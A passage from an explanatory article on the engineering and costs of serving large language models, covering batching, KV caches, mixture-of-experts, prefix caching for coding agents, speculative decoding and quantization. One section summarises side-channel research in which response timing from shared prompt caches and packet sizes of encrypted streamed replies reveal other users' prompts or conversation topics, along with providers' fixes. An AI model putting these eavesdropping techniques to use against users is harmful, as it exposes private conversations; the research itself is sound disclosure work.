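| FLOPs | 280 trillion | 0.14 trillion | 70 trillion |
| Time for the arithmetic | 35 ms | 0.02 ms | 9 ms |
| Time to read the weights | 5.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 2,600 ms |
| Minimum time | 35 ms | 5.2 ms | 2,600 ms |

Generating the reply takes a quarter as much arithmetic as processing the prompt but more than 70 times as long. Serving one request at a time would leave nearly all of the hardware's arithmetic capacity unused, so providers usually batch requests from many users and read the weights once for the whole batch at each step.

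### Why real systems are slower

No real system reaches these limits. For prefill, *How To Scale Your Model* assumes that a chip reaches at most about half of its peak arithmetic rate, which would double the 35 milliseconds to 70. *HBM Is Not All You Need* measured over 70% of peak for prompts longer than 4K tokens, but with smaller models that fitted on a single GPU.

Splitting a model across several GPUs adds communication. In tensor parallelism, the usual method within a server, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of every result. The GPUs must then combine their partial results before the model can continue. According to *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026), this happens twice in each layer for every generated token, or 160 times per token in a model with 80 layers. If each exchange takes one microsecond, the exchanges add 0.16 milliseconds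 per token, or 3% of the 5.2-millisecond minimum. If each takes ten microseconds, they add 1.6 milliseconds, and the user receives about 147 tokens per second instead of 191. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA's research division, concludes that these delays must be around one microsecond for high memory bandwidth to be useful.

Communication between GPUs slows prefill too. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) timed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model split across eight GPUs, with 16 prompts in a batch. The first token took 1,402 milliseconds with communication and 1,093 without it, so communication accounted for 22% of the time. For larger batches, the share ranged from 20% to 27%.

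Communication also limits how much speed a provider can gain by adding GPUs. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 70B occupies 70 GB, which 24 H100s could read in about 0.9 milliseconds. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, one user could get about 1,150 tokens per second. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) includes other delays in its model and puts the maximum at 189 tokens per second, reached with 24 GPUs.

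Actual times are also longer because the minimum times assume that a chip reads the next weights while it is still computing with the previous ones. How To Scale Your Model notes that software often fails to overlap these steps fully. For small batches with little communication, it says the actual time per token is often within 1.5 times the time needed to read the weights. In the example, that would mean up to 7.8 milliseconds per token, or at least about 128 tokens per second.

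### How much memory the context takes

Besides the weights, the GPUs have to hold the KV cache. Its size depends on the number of attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. Every head has its own queries, and the number of heads with their own keys and values determines how much the software has to store. For each token, the cache takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

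The factor of 2 covers one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each. Llama 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

This is 320 KiB per token, where a KiB is 1,024 bytes. The 2,000-token prompt in the example needs about 0.66 GB, which is small compared with the 140 GB of weights. A context of 128K tokens needs 40 GiB (43 GB), more than half of one H100's memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, calculate that a single request with a million-token context would need more than 300 GiB, over twice the size of the weights.

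Llama 70B has 64 query heads, and each group of eight shares one key-value head. This design, called grouped-query attention, makes the cache one-eighth as large as it would be if each query head had its own keys and values. Without it, a 128K context would need 320 GiB. Llama 2 13B, an earlier and smaller model, has a separate key-value head for each of its 40 query heads, and its cache takes 800 KiB per token, 2.5 times as much as Llama 70B's. How To Scale Your Model puts the 13B model's cache for one 8,192-token text at 6.7 GB, so four such texts take up more memory than the model's 26 GB of weights. It also reports that sharing keys and values has relatively little effect on a model's performance.

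A long context also slows decode, because each pass reads the cache as well as the weights. For a single user, the minimum time per token becomes

(weight size + KV cache size) / total memory bandwidth

On the eight H100s, reading the cache for a 2,000-token context adds less than 1% to the 5.2 milliseconds needed to read the weights once. A 128K-token context adds 1.6 milliseconds, or about 31%. The cache also grows with every generated token. Li and colleagues calculate that a similar model generating 32K tokens after a 128K-token prompt reads a total of 1.4 to 1.6 petabytes from the cache. At full bandwidth, eight H100s would need about a minute for those reads, plus nearly three minutes to read the weights 32,768 times.

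Grouped-query attention raises the arithmetic intensity of this step, because the chip reads each key and value once and uses it for eight query heads. With 16-bit numbers, that gives about 8 FLOPs per byte, still far below the H100's 295. Batching does not raise the intensity, because each request normally has its own cache.

In prefill, by contrast, a long context mainly adds arithmetic. At their peak rate, the eight GPUs would take about 5.2 seconds to process a 128K-token prompt, with more than half of that time spent on attention between tokens. The prompt is about 66 times as long as the 2,000-token one but takes more than 140 times as long to process.

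Even with a large cache, inference needs much less memory than training the same model. How To Scale Your Model estimates that training Llama 2 13B might take 40 GB for the parameters, 100 GB for the extra numbers the training program uses to update them, and 2.5 TB for intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Inference has no backward pass, so the software can discard intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them.

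### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model needs more arithmetic for every token as it gets larger. A mixture-of-experts model can grow without needing more arithmetic per token. It replaces the single MLP in a block with many MLPs of similar or smaller size, called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts, and the layer adds up their outputs. The parameters the model uses for a given token are its active parameters, and their number is the N in the 2N rule.

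DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes a large example in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3%, are active for any one token. Some of its experts are shared, meaning they process every token, and the rest process only the tokens routed to them. In most layers, the router chooses experts using scores computed from the token's vector, but in the first few layers a fixed formula assigns them based on which token it is.

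By the 2N rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 98 billion FLOPs per token before attention. That is 30% less than the dense 70-billion-parameter model, even though it has 23 times as many parameters. By the 6N rule for training, which also counts active parameters, pre-training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOPs. Inference would require the same amount of computation after about 99 trillion tokens.

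The memory has to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters, because the next token may go to any expert. At two bytes each, they would fill 3.2 TB, the full memory of 40 H100s. DeepSeek stores the routed experts' weights in a 4-bit format, but even if every parameter took 4 bits, the total would be 800 GB, more than eight H100s can hold. A provider therefore needs a large installation to run the model, even for a few users.

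Total parameters can also affect speed. When the model decodes for one user, each pass reads only the weights of the experts that the token uses. But in prefill, the tokens of a long prompt go to different experts, so the pass may have to read almost all the weights while each expert processes only a small share of the tokens. This lowers arithmetic intensity. If all its weights were 16-bit and a prompt's tokens reached every expert, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need a prompt of about 9,600 tokens to become compute-bound on H100s, compared with about 300 for a dense model.

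Experts replace the MLPs and leave attention unchanged, so using them does not shrink the KV cache. DeepSeek reduced the cache separately, by compressing the stored keys and values.

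## Serving many users on the same hardware

When the 70-billion-parameter model decodes for one user, the eight GPUs spend 5.2 milliseconds per token reading weights and 0.02 milliseconds on arithmetic. Batching uses the idle arithmetic capacity. If 32 users are each waiting for their next token, the GPUs can read every weight once and apply it to all 32 users' vectors. The pass still takes about 5.2 milliseconds but produces 32 tokens.

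### How far batching helps

The time to read the weights is the same for any batch, whereas the arithmetic grows with the number of requests. For a dense model with N parameters at two bytes each and a batch of B requests:

reading time = 2N / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2N × B / arithmetic rate

The two times are equal when B is the arithmetic rate divided by the memory bandwidth, which is about 295 for an H100. N cancels out, so the threshold depends on the chip and not on the model, as *How fast can an LLM go?* points out. An extra user adds almost no time to the pass until B reaches this threshold, after which arithmetic sets the length of the pass and every extra user slows everyone down.

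That calculation leaves out the KV caches, and each request in a batch needs its own, as imec notes. The table gives upper limits on speed in tokens per second, first counting only the weights and then adding a 2,000-token context for each user.

| Batch | Per user, weights only | All users, weights only | Per user, with caches | All users, with caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 191 | 191 | 191 |
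| 32 | 191 | 6,100 | 166 | 5,300 |
| 300 | 188 | 56,500 | 80 | 23,900 |

At a batch of 300, the caches take up 197 GB, more than the weights. Each additional user adds about 0.024 milliseconds of reading and 0.018 milliseconds of arithmetic, so reading takes longer than arithmetic at any batch size. For this model and chip, this is true whenever the average context exceeds about 1,500 tokens. The threshold of 295 therefore applies only to short conversations.

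Long contexts also limit how many requests fit. The weights leave 500 GB of the eight GPUs' memory free, enough for 11 contexts of 128K tokens. Each pass must read nearly all of the memory, which takes 23 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 44 tokens per second. The server produces about 480 tokens per second in total, a fiftieth of what it could produce for 300 users with short contexts.

A few long requests can slow down a whole batch. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (*AlignedServe*, 2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on H100s in batches of 64 requests. Once the replies had reached 600 tokens, a pass took 13.5 milliseconds if every prompt was 32 tokens long, and 21.7 milliseconds if four of them were 4,096 tokens. At full bandwidth, reading the four larger caches should add only about 2.5 milliseconds. They attribute the slowdown to waiting, since a pass cannot end until the model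 has finished the token with the longest context. Grouping requests of similar length raised decode throughput by up to 1.98 times in their tests, but their system must hold the caches of waiting requests in the computer's main memory.

An operator therefore has to trade throughput against each user's speed. Masood and colleagues put human reading speed at one token every 150 to 300 milliseconds, and even the slowest case in the table is more than ten times as fast. But people do not read an agent's intermediate steps or a model's hidden reasoning, so a faster model shortens the wait for those. No single batch size is best, so *Inference economics of language models* searches for the highest speed available at each cost.

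### Keeping the batch full

Replies differ in length, so if the software keeps a batch together until the longest reply is complete, most of its places are soon empty. A batch with 31 replies of 100 tokens and one of 1,000 runs for 1,000 passes. Its 32 places could produce 32,000 tokens in that time, but they produce only 4,100, or 13%. Orca, a research system from 2022, introduced continuous batching, in which the software updates the batch after every pass, replacing finished requests with waiting ones. The drawback is that new prompts have to be processed while other users' replies are still being generated.

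A full batch also needs memory for every cache, and the length of a reply is not known in advance. The simple solution is to reserve one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest text allowed. Suppose the limit is 8,192 tokens and a typical request uses 2,500. The 500 GB left after loading the weights would then fit only 186 reservations, although it could hold 610 caches of the typical size.

vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, instead divides the memory into small pages. It gives a request another page whenever the last one fills up and keeps a table of where the pages are, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs. Each request wastes at most part of one page. The drawback is that a cache ends up scattered across the memory. According to He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage*, this slows down copying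 it to a solid-state drive (SSD), because such drives handle small, scattered accesses badly. Memory can also still run out if many replies turn out long, and the software then has to suspend some requests.

### Keeping long prompts from blocking replies

For a 128K-token prompt, prefill takes at least 5.2 seconds on the eight GPUs. If a busy server processes the prompt in a single pass, every other reply in the batch stops for that long.

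Chunked prefill, which the Sarathi system introduced, limits the number of tokens in each pass. The software first includes one token for every reply in progress, then fills the remaining space with a piece of the waiting prompt. With pieces of 512 tokens, the long prompt takes 256 passes of about 20 milliseconds each, so the other replies slow down but keep going. The operator has to choose the piece size. In tests by Masood and colleagues, pieces of about 1,000 tokens gave 20% more throughput on average than pieces of 512, but the time between tokens rose by 30%.

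Another solution is to run prefill and decode on separate machines, which engineers call disaggregation. Long prompts then cannot interrupt replies, and the operator can choose different hardware for each phase. But the prefill machine must send the finished KV cache to the decode machine. Over a link that carries 50 GB per second, the 0.66 GB cache of a 2,000-token prompt takes 13 milliseconds to send, more than a third of the 35 milliseconds that prefill takes at peak speed. For a 128K-token prompt, the transfer takes 0.9 seconds, only about a sixth of the prefill time, because attention makes prefill time grow faster than cache size as prompts get longer. Software can overlap some of the transfer with prefill by sending each layer's keys and values as soon as they are ready.

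On eight AMD GPUs divided equally between prefill and decode, Masood and colleagues found that transfers reduced throughput by an average factor of 1.4 and lengthened the time to the first token by a factor of 1.9. They also note that the prefill machines' memory empties after each transfer while the decode machines' memory fills up, so up to half of the total capacity can go unused. Their system, RAPID-Serve, runs the two phases side by side on the same GPUs without combining them in one pass. It improved throughput by an average factor of 1.7, although the phases compete for memory bandwidth. These measurements come from a single server, and disaggregation is more useful in a large installation, where an operator can adjust the number of machines for each phase.

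### Spreading experts over many GPUs

Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. Suppose each layer has 256 experts and the router picks eight for every token. A batch of 32 tokens produces 256 assignments, an average of one per expert, so the GPUs read a large share of the weights and use most of them for only one or two tokens. A batch of 8,192 tokens would give each expert an average of 256 tokens to process. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 9,600 tokens in each decode pass to become compute-bound, each from a separate request, even without counting the caches.

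Expert parallelism makes large batches possible by placing different experts on different GPUs and pooling the requests of the whole group. Each GPU reads only its own experts' weights but receives tokens from all the pooled requests. In every mixture-of-experts layer, the network must carry each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its experts and return the results. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, and a layer cannot finish until the busiest GPU does. Operators can store extra copies of the busiest experts, but this takes more memory. The method is only worthwhile under heavy traffic, because the large batches don't form otherwise.

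### Prefix caching and agents

A token's keys and values do not depend on later text, so two prompts that start with the same 10,000 tokens have the same first 10,000 KV cache entries, apart from numerical noise. Prefix caching keeps these entries after a request ends, so the next request with the same beginning can skip that part of prefill. Providers usually call this prompt caching, and many charge less for the tokens it covers.

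Caching matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools such as a file reader or a test suite. After each tool call, the software sends the model the whole history again with the new result added at the end. *Callo* (Ou and Lentz, 2026) cites data from 4,764 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the median session made 38 requests with an average context of about 62,000 tokens. On the eight H100s, prefill for a 62,000-token prompt would take at least 1.7 seconds. If all but the last 2,000 tokens were in the cache, it would take less than 0.1 seconds.

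*TraceLab* (2026) examined coding-agent sessions with Claude and with OpenAI's Codex and found that 95.7% of prompt tokens came from the cache. The share was 97.5% for requests that followed a tool result and 84.4% for those that followed a message from the user. People's pauses before replying probably explain much of the difference. In one session, the cached history disappeared after ten minutes without activity, and the model had to process it again.

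Servers delete caches because they take up so much GPU memory. For Llama 70B, the cache for a 62,000-token history takes up 20 GB, so the eight GPUs could hold about 24 such caches. Operators can move idle caches to main memory or to SSDs, which cost roughly a hundredth as much per gigabyte as main memory, according to He and colleagues. SSDs are much slower, though, so the software has to start loading a cache before the model uses it.

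Editing the history also causes problems, because a change near the beginning invalidates the cache for everything after it. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, can replace old tool results with short placeholders to keep its prompts small. When Ou and Lentz recorded such sessions with Llama 3.3 70B, 79% of requests lost part of their cache this way, and the server had to prefill a median of 3,100 tokens after each loss. Keeping ten recent results instead of five reduced the share to 58% but raised the median prefill to 8,300 tokens. Shortening prompts can therefore make an agent wait longer for each reply.

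*Observation, Not Prediction* (Ding, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scheduling can gain from cache reuse. The workload was agent runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The first prompt was typically tens of thousands of tokens long, while later turns added hundreds. Full disaggregation sends every turn back to a prefill machine, even though the decode machine already holds nearly all of the history. The paper's system uses the prefill machine only for the first turn, then moves the cache once and keeps the conversation on one decode machine.

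Compared with a system that predicts, turn by turn, where to run each prefill, this approach cut the 95th-percentile wait by 51% and improved energy efficiency by 7.5%. The wait is the time until the agent produces something for the user to read, ignoring tool calls, and only one conversation in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile. In a separate test, prefix caching cut the time to the first token by a factor of about 100 for long inputs.

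In these experiments, Ding and colleagues used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, to leave room for large caches, and ran it on A40s, an older type of GPU. Reading the cache takes up more of each pass in a model this small than in a 70-billion-parameter model, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real coding sessions and concentrated on which caches to keep. Predicting reuse from the agent's tool calls, at best, cut the number of discarded cache entries by a factor of 2 to 2.6 and made sessions finish about 3.5 times faster. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving*, a survey by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), cautions that researchers typically test scheduling methods on controlled workloads, with little analysis of sudden bursts of traffic or of many customers sharing a system.

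### What response times reveal

A model replies faster when the opening text of a prompt is already cached. If customers share a prefix cache, one customer's response time depends on what others have recently sent, so an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else's prompt began with the same text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used statistical tests on response times to look for this effect in 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight services, seven of which shared the cache among all users. Response times separated cached prompts from new ones with an average precision of mostly about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Gu and colleagues did not consider it practical to extract a whole unknown prompt this way, but confirming a guess is easier and could reveal, for example, whether a coworker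 has submitted a particular document. After they reported their findings, at least five providers made changes.

*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the size of the risk depends on the length of the shared prefix, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware. Reusing a long prefix on a large model saves more time than reusing a short one on a small model, so it should be easier to detect.

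Separate caches for each customer remove this leak, but the model then has to process common text again for every customer. *Mirage* (2026) tries to avoid this repeated work by keeping a shared cache and disguising response times when somebody appears to be probing it. Isolation should add little processing for coding agents, since most of what they reuse is the history of their own session. It adds more for an application that puts the same long instructions in front of thousands of users' short questions.

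*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that by 2026 most providers kept a separate cache for each account or organization. This protects users only if the provider can tell them apart. The paper examines OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers. If OpenRouter sends different customers' requests under the same organizational credentials, a provider may treat those customers as one organization and have them share a cache.

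### What encrypted traffic reveals

Information can also leak through network traffic, without a shared cache. Chat services usually send a reply over an encrypted connection, piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the text, but anyone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider or Wi-Fi operator, can still see the size and timing of each piece.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering and 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to identify the topic from the encrypted traffic alone. Each classifier's score combined the share of target conversations it found with the share of conversations it flagged that were on the topic, with 100% being perfect. The best classifier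 scored above 97% for 17 of the models. Scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models. The sizes of the pieces usually revealed more than their timing.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms. They had too little data to support this firmly. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate of one in 4,000. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce an average of 2.5 false alarms for every 0.2 correct ones, so more than 90% of alarms would be wrong. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. However, their classifiers kept improving with more training data, and longer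 conversations, which they did not test, may reveal more.

Several providers changed their services after McDonald and Bar Or alerted them in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI acted in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some others declined or did not respond. OpenAI, and later Microsoft, began adding random text of varying length to each piece of a reply to disguise its size. This padding lowered the score for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service from 97.5% to 92.9%. In a simulation, sending five tokens at a time lowered the score for OpenAI's own version of the model from 98.2% to 94.8%, and it lowered the score more for most other models. Dummy messages had a similar effect but doubled or tripled the traffic.

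*Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post on the study, nevertheless describes the remaining risk on the company's service as no longer practical. Both statements can be true, because a classifier that scores in the low nineties can still raise many false alarms when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on one service, but at a setting that found a tenth of the target conversations, only 2.3% of its projected alarms were correct. However, Microsoft was judging its own fix, and a better classifier could change the result. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the technique outside research.

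Methods that speed up decoding can also leak information. Speculative decoding produces several tokens at once when the text is easy to predict, so the timing of a reply depends on its content. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the summary of a study in which observers tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. At a temperature of 0.3, they succeeded more than 75% of the time with each of four speculative decoding methods, compared with 2% for random guessing. At a temperature of 1.0, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6% depending on the method.

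## Ways to make each token cheaper

Batching and caching make better use of the hardware without changing the model. A provider can also change how the model produces each token. Speculative decoding does this without changing the probability of any reply. Quantization, more efficient forms of attention and distillation replace the model with an approximation, so someone has to test what the approximation gets wrong.

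### Drafting and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, proposed using the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle to check guesses about the next tokens. A small draft model generates the next g tokens, one pass per token. The large model, called the target, then processes all of them in a single pass, as it would part of a prompt, and computes its own probabilities at every position. The chip reads the target's weights only once, so checking four tokens takes hardly longer than generating one.

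Let q(x) be the probability that the draft model gave to token x, and p(x) the probability that the target gives it. The software goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

At the first rejection, speculative decoding discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the target model's probabilities for the next position. Each pass of the target model therefore yields between one and g + 1 tokens.

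Suppose the two models disagree about how to continue "The soup was too":

| Token | Target, p | Draft, q | Chance of acceptance if drafted | Drafted and accepted | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| salty | 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| loud | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "salty" more often than the target model would, so the software rejects 40% of those proposals, or a fifth of all cases. It always replaces them with "hot", the only word the draft model proposes too rarely. Each word's overall probability then matches the target model's.

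The proof for any p and q takes a few lines. The chance that the draft model proposes x and the software accepts it is

q(x) × min(1, p(x) / q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

The chance of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of these terms over the vocabulary. Since p adds up to 1, this equals the sum of max(0, p − q). After a rejection, the software picks x with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)) divided by that same sum. The sum cancels, so replacements contribute max(0, p(x) − q(x)), and the total is

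min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

This holds at every position given the tokens before it, so it holds for the whole reply. It also holds for any draft model, however bad, because a poor draft slows generation but doesn't change the probabilities. The software applies any temperature or top-p setting before comparing p with q.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that speculative decoding's outputs sometimes differed in practice from those of ordinary decoding, even with greedy decoding. They attribute the differences to numerical noise rather than the method, because reply lengths also varied with batch size when they turned speculation off.

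### How many tokens a pass yields

Let a be the average chance that the software accepts a drafted token, which is the sum of min(p, q), or 0.8 in the soup example. Assume that this chance is the same at every position and independent of the others. The first token of a pass is certain, the second requires one acceptance, the third requires two, and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

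1 + a + a² + … + aᵍ = (1 − aᵍ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this comes to 0.672 / 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. The target model processes five positions to produce them, so it does about 49% more arithmetic per token than in ordinary decoding.

Acceptance rates vary by position in practice. Instead of assuming a constant rate, *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) adds up the probabilities that all draft tokens up to each position are accepted. If the rates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. In the reverse order, the average is only 2.7, because an early rejection discards all the draft tokens after it.

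Drafting takes time too. If one pass of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, the speed-up is

tokens per pass / (1 + g × c)

Liu and colleagues used separate draft models to propose three tokens at a time. On school mathematics problems, the acceptance rate was 75% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 81% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, yet the Llama model gained considerably more speed. It gained more because its draft passes were relatively shorter, taking about 12.5% as long as a target pass, compared with an estimated 37.5% for the Qwen model. With those acceptance rates as a, the formula predicts speed-ups of about 2.0 and 1.4, respectively.

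Developers have found ways to draft tokens with less computation. EAGLE, a widely used method, trains a small extra module that works from the target model's internal vectors. In multi-token prediction, the developer trains such a module together with the model, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V4. The simplest method finds an earlier passage that matches the last few tokens and copies what came next. Liu and colleagues found that copying was generally the weakest method, but for two of their models it beat EAGLE at editing code, where much of the output repeats the input. In Leviathan and colleagues' translation test, even drafting from a table of which word tends to follow which gave a speed-up of 1.25 times, with an acceptance rate of about 0.2. They made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times faster by using small transformers as drafters.

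### Why large batches gain less

Speculative decoding and batching use the same idle arithmetic capacity. With four drafted tokens, each request adds five tokens to a pass instead of one, so an H100, which becomes compute-bound at about 295 tokens per pass, reaches that point with about 59 requests. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of tokens a pass can check per request to the chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, divided by the batch size. For an A100, whose ratio is about 153, the limit is 19 tokens per request in a batch of 8 and fewer than 5 in a batch of 32.

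For the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, speculative decoding can make generation at most 3.4 times as fast for a single user, ignoring the time to draft. With 300 users and very short contexts, arithmetic already limits the speed of each pass, and speculative decoding would cut total output by about a third. With 300 users and 2,000 tokens of context each, the maximum speed-up is about 1.6 times. Longer contexts help because the chip can read a request's KV cache once and use it to check all of that request's drafted tokens.

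Recent measurements are mostly consistent with this account. Liu and colleagues ran vLLM on H100s and found that EAGLE's speed-up for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128. For a 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, it fell from 1.96 times with one request to 1.72 times with 32. *AgentSpec* (2026) found a much steeper decline for a coding agent running on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A newer version of EAGLE made the agent more than 2.5 times faster at a batch size of 1, but at batch sizes above 32, speculation was slower than ordinary decoding.

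*Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports an exception in Llama 3.1 8B, whose speed-up from speculative decoding grew with batch size. The speed-up shrank with batch size for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Operators therefore have to measure, for each model and workload, the batch size at which speculative decoding stops helping.

The best published gains still come from small batches. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), which devotes more computation to drafting, reports an average speed-up of almost five times over ordinary decoding, with the largest gains at low batch sizes. *Inference economics of language models* estimates the gain for a provider that can choose its batch size freely. In its model, an 80% acceptance rate lets Llama 3 70B generate tokens 66% faster at the same cost per token, and doubles the speed of a 405-billion-parameter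 model.

Most of the remaining waste is in checking tokens that the target model then rejects. Liu and colleagues estimate that switching to whichever drafting method is likely to succeed could raise the speed-up to 4.9 times, though this comes from an idealised analysis, not a working system.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software needs a rule for mapping the model's weights onto them. The simplest rule is to divide each weight in a group by a common scale factor and round the result to a whole number between −7 and 7.

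For example, quantization can store the weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.07 and −0.70 as integers from −7 to 7. The largest magnitude is 0.70, so the scale factor is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing each weight by 0.1 and rounding gives 4, −1, 1 and −7. To use the weights, the chip multiplies these integers by the scale factor and gets 0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.7. No weight is off by more than 0.03, but the errors affect the output. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1, the weighted sum is −0.20 instead of −0.33. In a real layer with thousands of weights, many of the errors cancel, but not all.

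Adding an outlier, a fifth weight of 3.5, raises the scale factor to 0.5. The first four weights then become 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, so two of them are lost to rounding. The usual remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale factor, so that an outlier affects only its own group. The 4-bit format that DeepSeek uses has one scale factor for every 32 weights, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Its 16 codes also represent unevenly spaced values. Before scaling, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which gives finer steps near zero, where most weights lie.

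At 4.25 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to about 37 GB and fits on one H100. On eight H100s, the minimum time to read the weights falls from 5.2 milliseconds to 1.4, so decode for a single user could be nearly four times as fast if nothing else slowed it down. Prefill gains less because arithmetic limits its speed, so it gets faster only if the chip can multiply low-precision numbers faster. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current hardware multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers.

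### Quantizing after training

A developer can quantize both the weights and the KV cache of a finished model without further training. Storing Llama 70B's cache for a 128K-token context at 4 bits per number instead of 16 would shrink it from 43 GB to about 11 GB. Jiang and colleagues survey methods that go further, with several averaging around two bits per number and one as low as 1.2.

Outliers are the main obstacle here too, and they follow different patterns in keys and values. Many methods therefore use one scale factor per channel (one position in the vector, across many tokens) for keys and one per token for values. Others store the outliers separately with more bits. Methods that reach one or two bits often use vector quantization, which replaces a group of numbers with the index of the nearest pattern in a stored table.

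Storing numbers in fewer bits does not guarantee faster inference. Jiang and colleagues point out that the chip has to convert the numbers back before using them, which takes time unless the software combines the conversion with other work. Saving memory is more likely to save time when reading memory was the bottleneck. They also warn that quality is harder to preserve at very low bit widths, because very few values are available to represent both the outliers and all the other numbers.

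### Training with quantization

The alternative is quantization-aware training, in which the model adapts to the rounding while it is still being trained. DeepSeek did this for V4's expert weights during post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a developer teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. This is easily confused with "post-training quantization," which usually means quantizing a model after all training has finished.

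DeepSeek's training program keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight. For every forward pass, it rounds the weights to 4 bits, then converts them to an 8-bit format for the arithmetic. The conversion adds no further rounding error because the 8-bit format has enough range to absorb the scale factors. The training loss therefore reflects the 4-bit weights. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. The program therefore calculates the gradient as if the rounding had not happened and applies it to the master copy.

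The master copy is necessary because single updates are too small to change the rounded weight. Suppose a master weight is 0.42, the available values are 0.1 apart, and each update subtracts 0.01. After the first update, the rounded weight is still 0.4. After eight, the master weight is 0.34 and the rounded weight drops to 0.3. Without a master copy, the program would round the weight back to 0.4 after every update, and the weight would never change.

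DeepSeek used real 4-bit weights for rollouts in reinforcement learning, so the model that generated the training attempts behaved like the one that users receive. A model quantized only after training can't adjust to the lower precision in this way. Training with quantization takes extra work, which only the developer can do at full scale. According to Hugging Face's article on the release, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, the versions for general use have 4-bit experts, while the base models, which have had only pre-training, use 8 bits throughout.

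### Compressing and selecting stored tokens

Quantization makes each cache entry smaller, but a long context still has many entries. A model can reduce their number by merging neighbouring tokens, or have each new token attend to only some of them. DeepSeek-V4 does both, using two types of attention layer that mostly alternate through the network.

Compressed sparse attention merges tokens at a ratio of four to one, so a context of one million tokens becomes 250,000 entries. Each entry is a weighted average of eight tokens, some of which it shares with neighbouring entries, and trained parameters determine how much each token contributes. A small scoring network, the indexer, scores every entry against the current token, and the layer attends only to the 1,024 highest-scoring entries in the Pro model, or 512 in the smaller Flash model. The indexer still has to score all 250,000 entries, but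 it uses short 4-bit vectors, so each score takes little computation.

Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the layer to attend to all of them. These layers give the model a coarse view of the whole text, and the other layers show it a few places in more detail.

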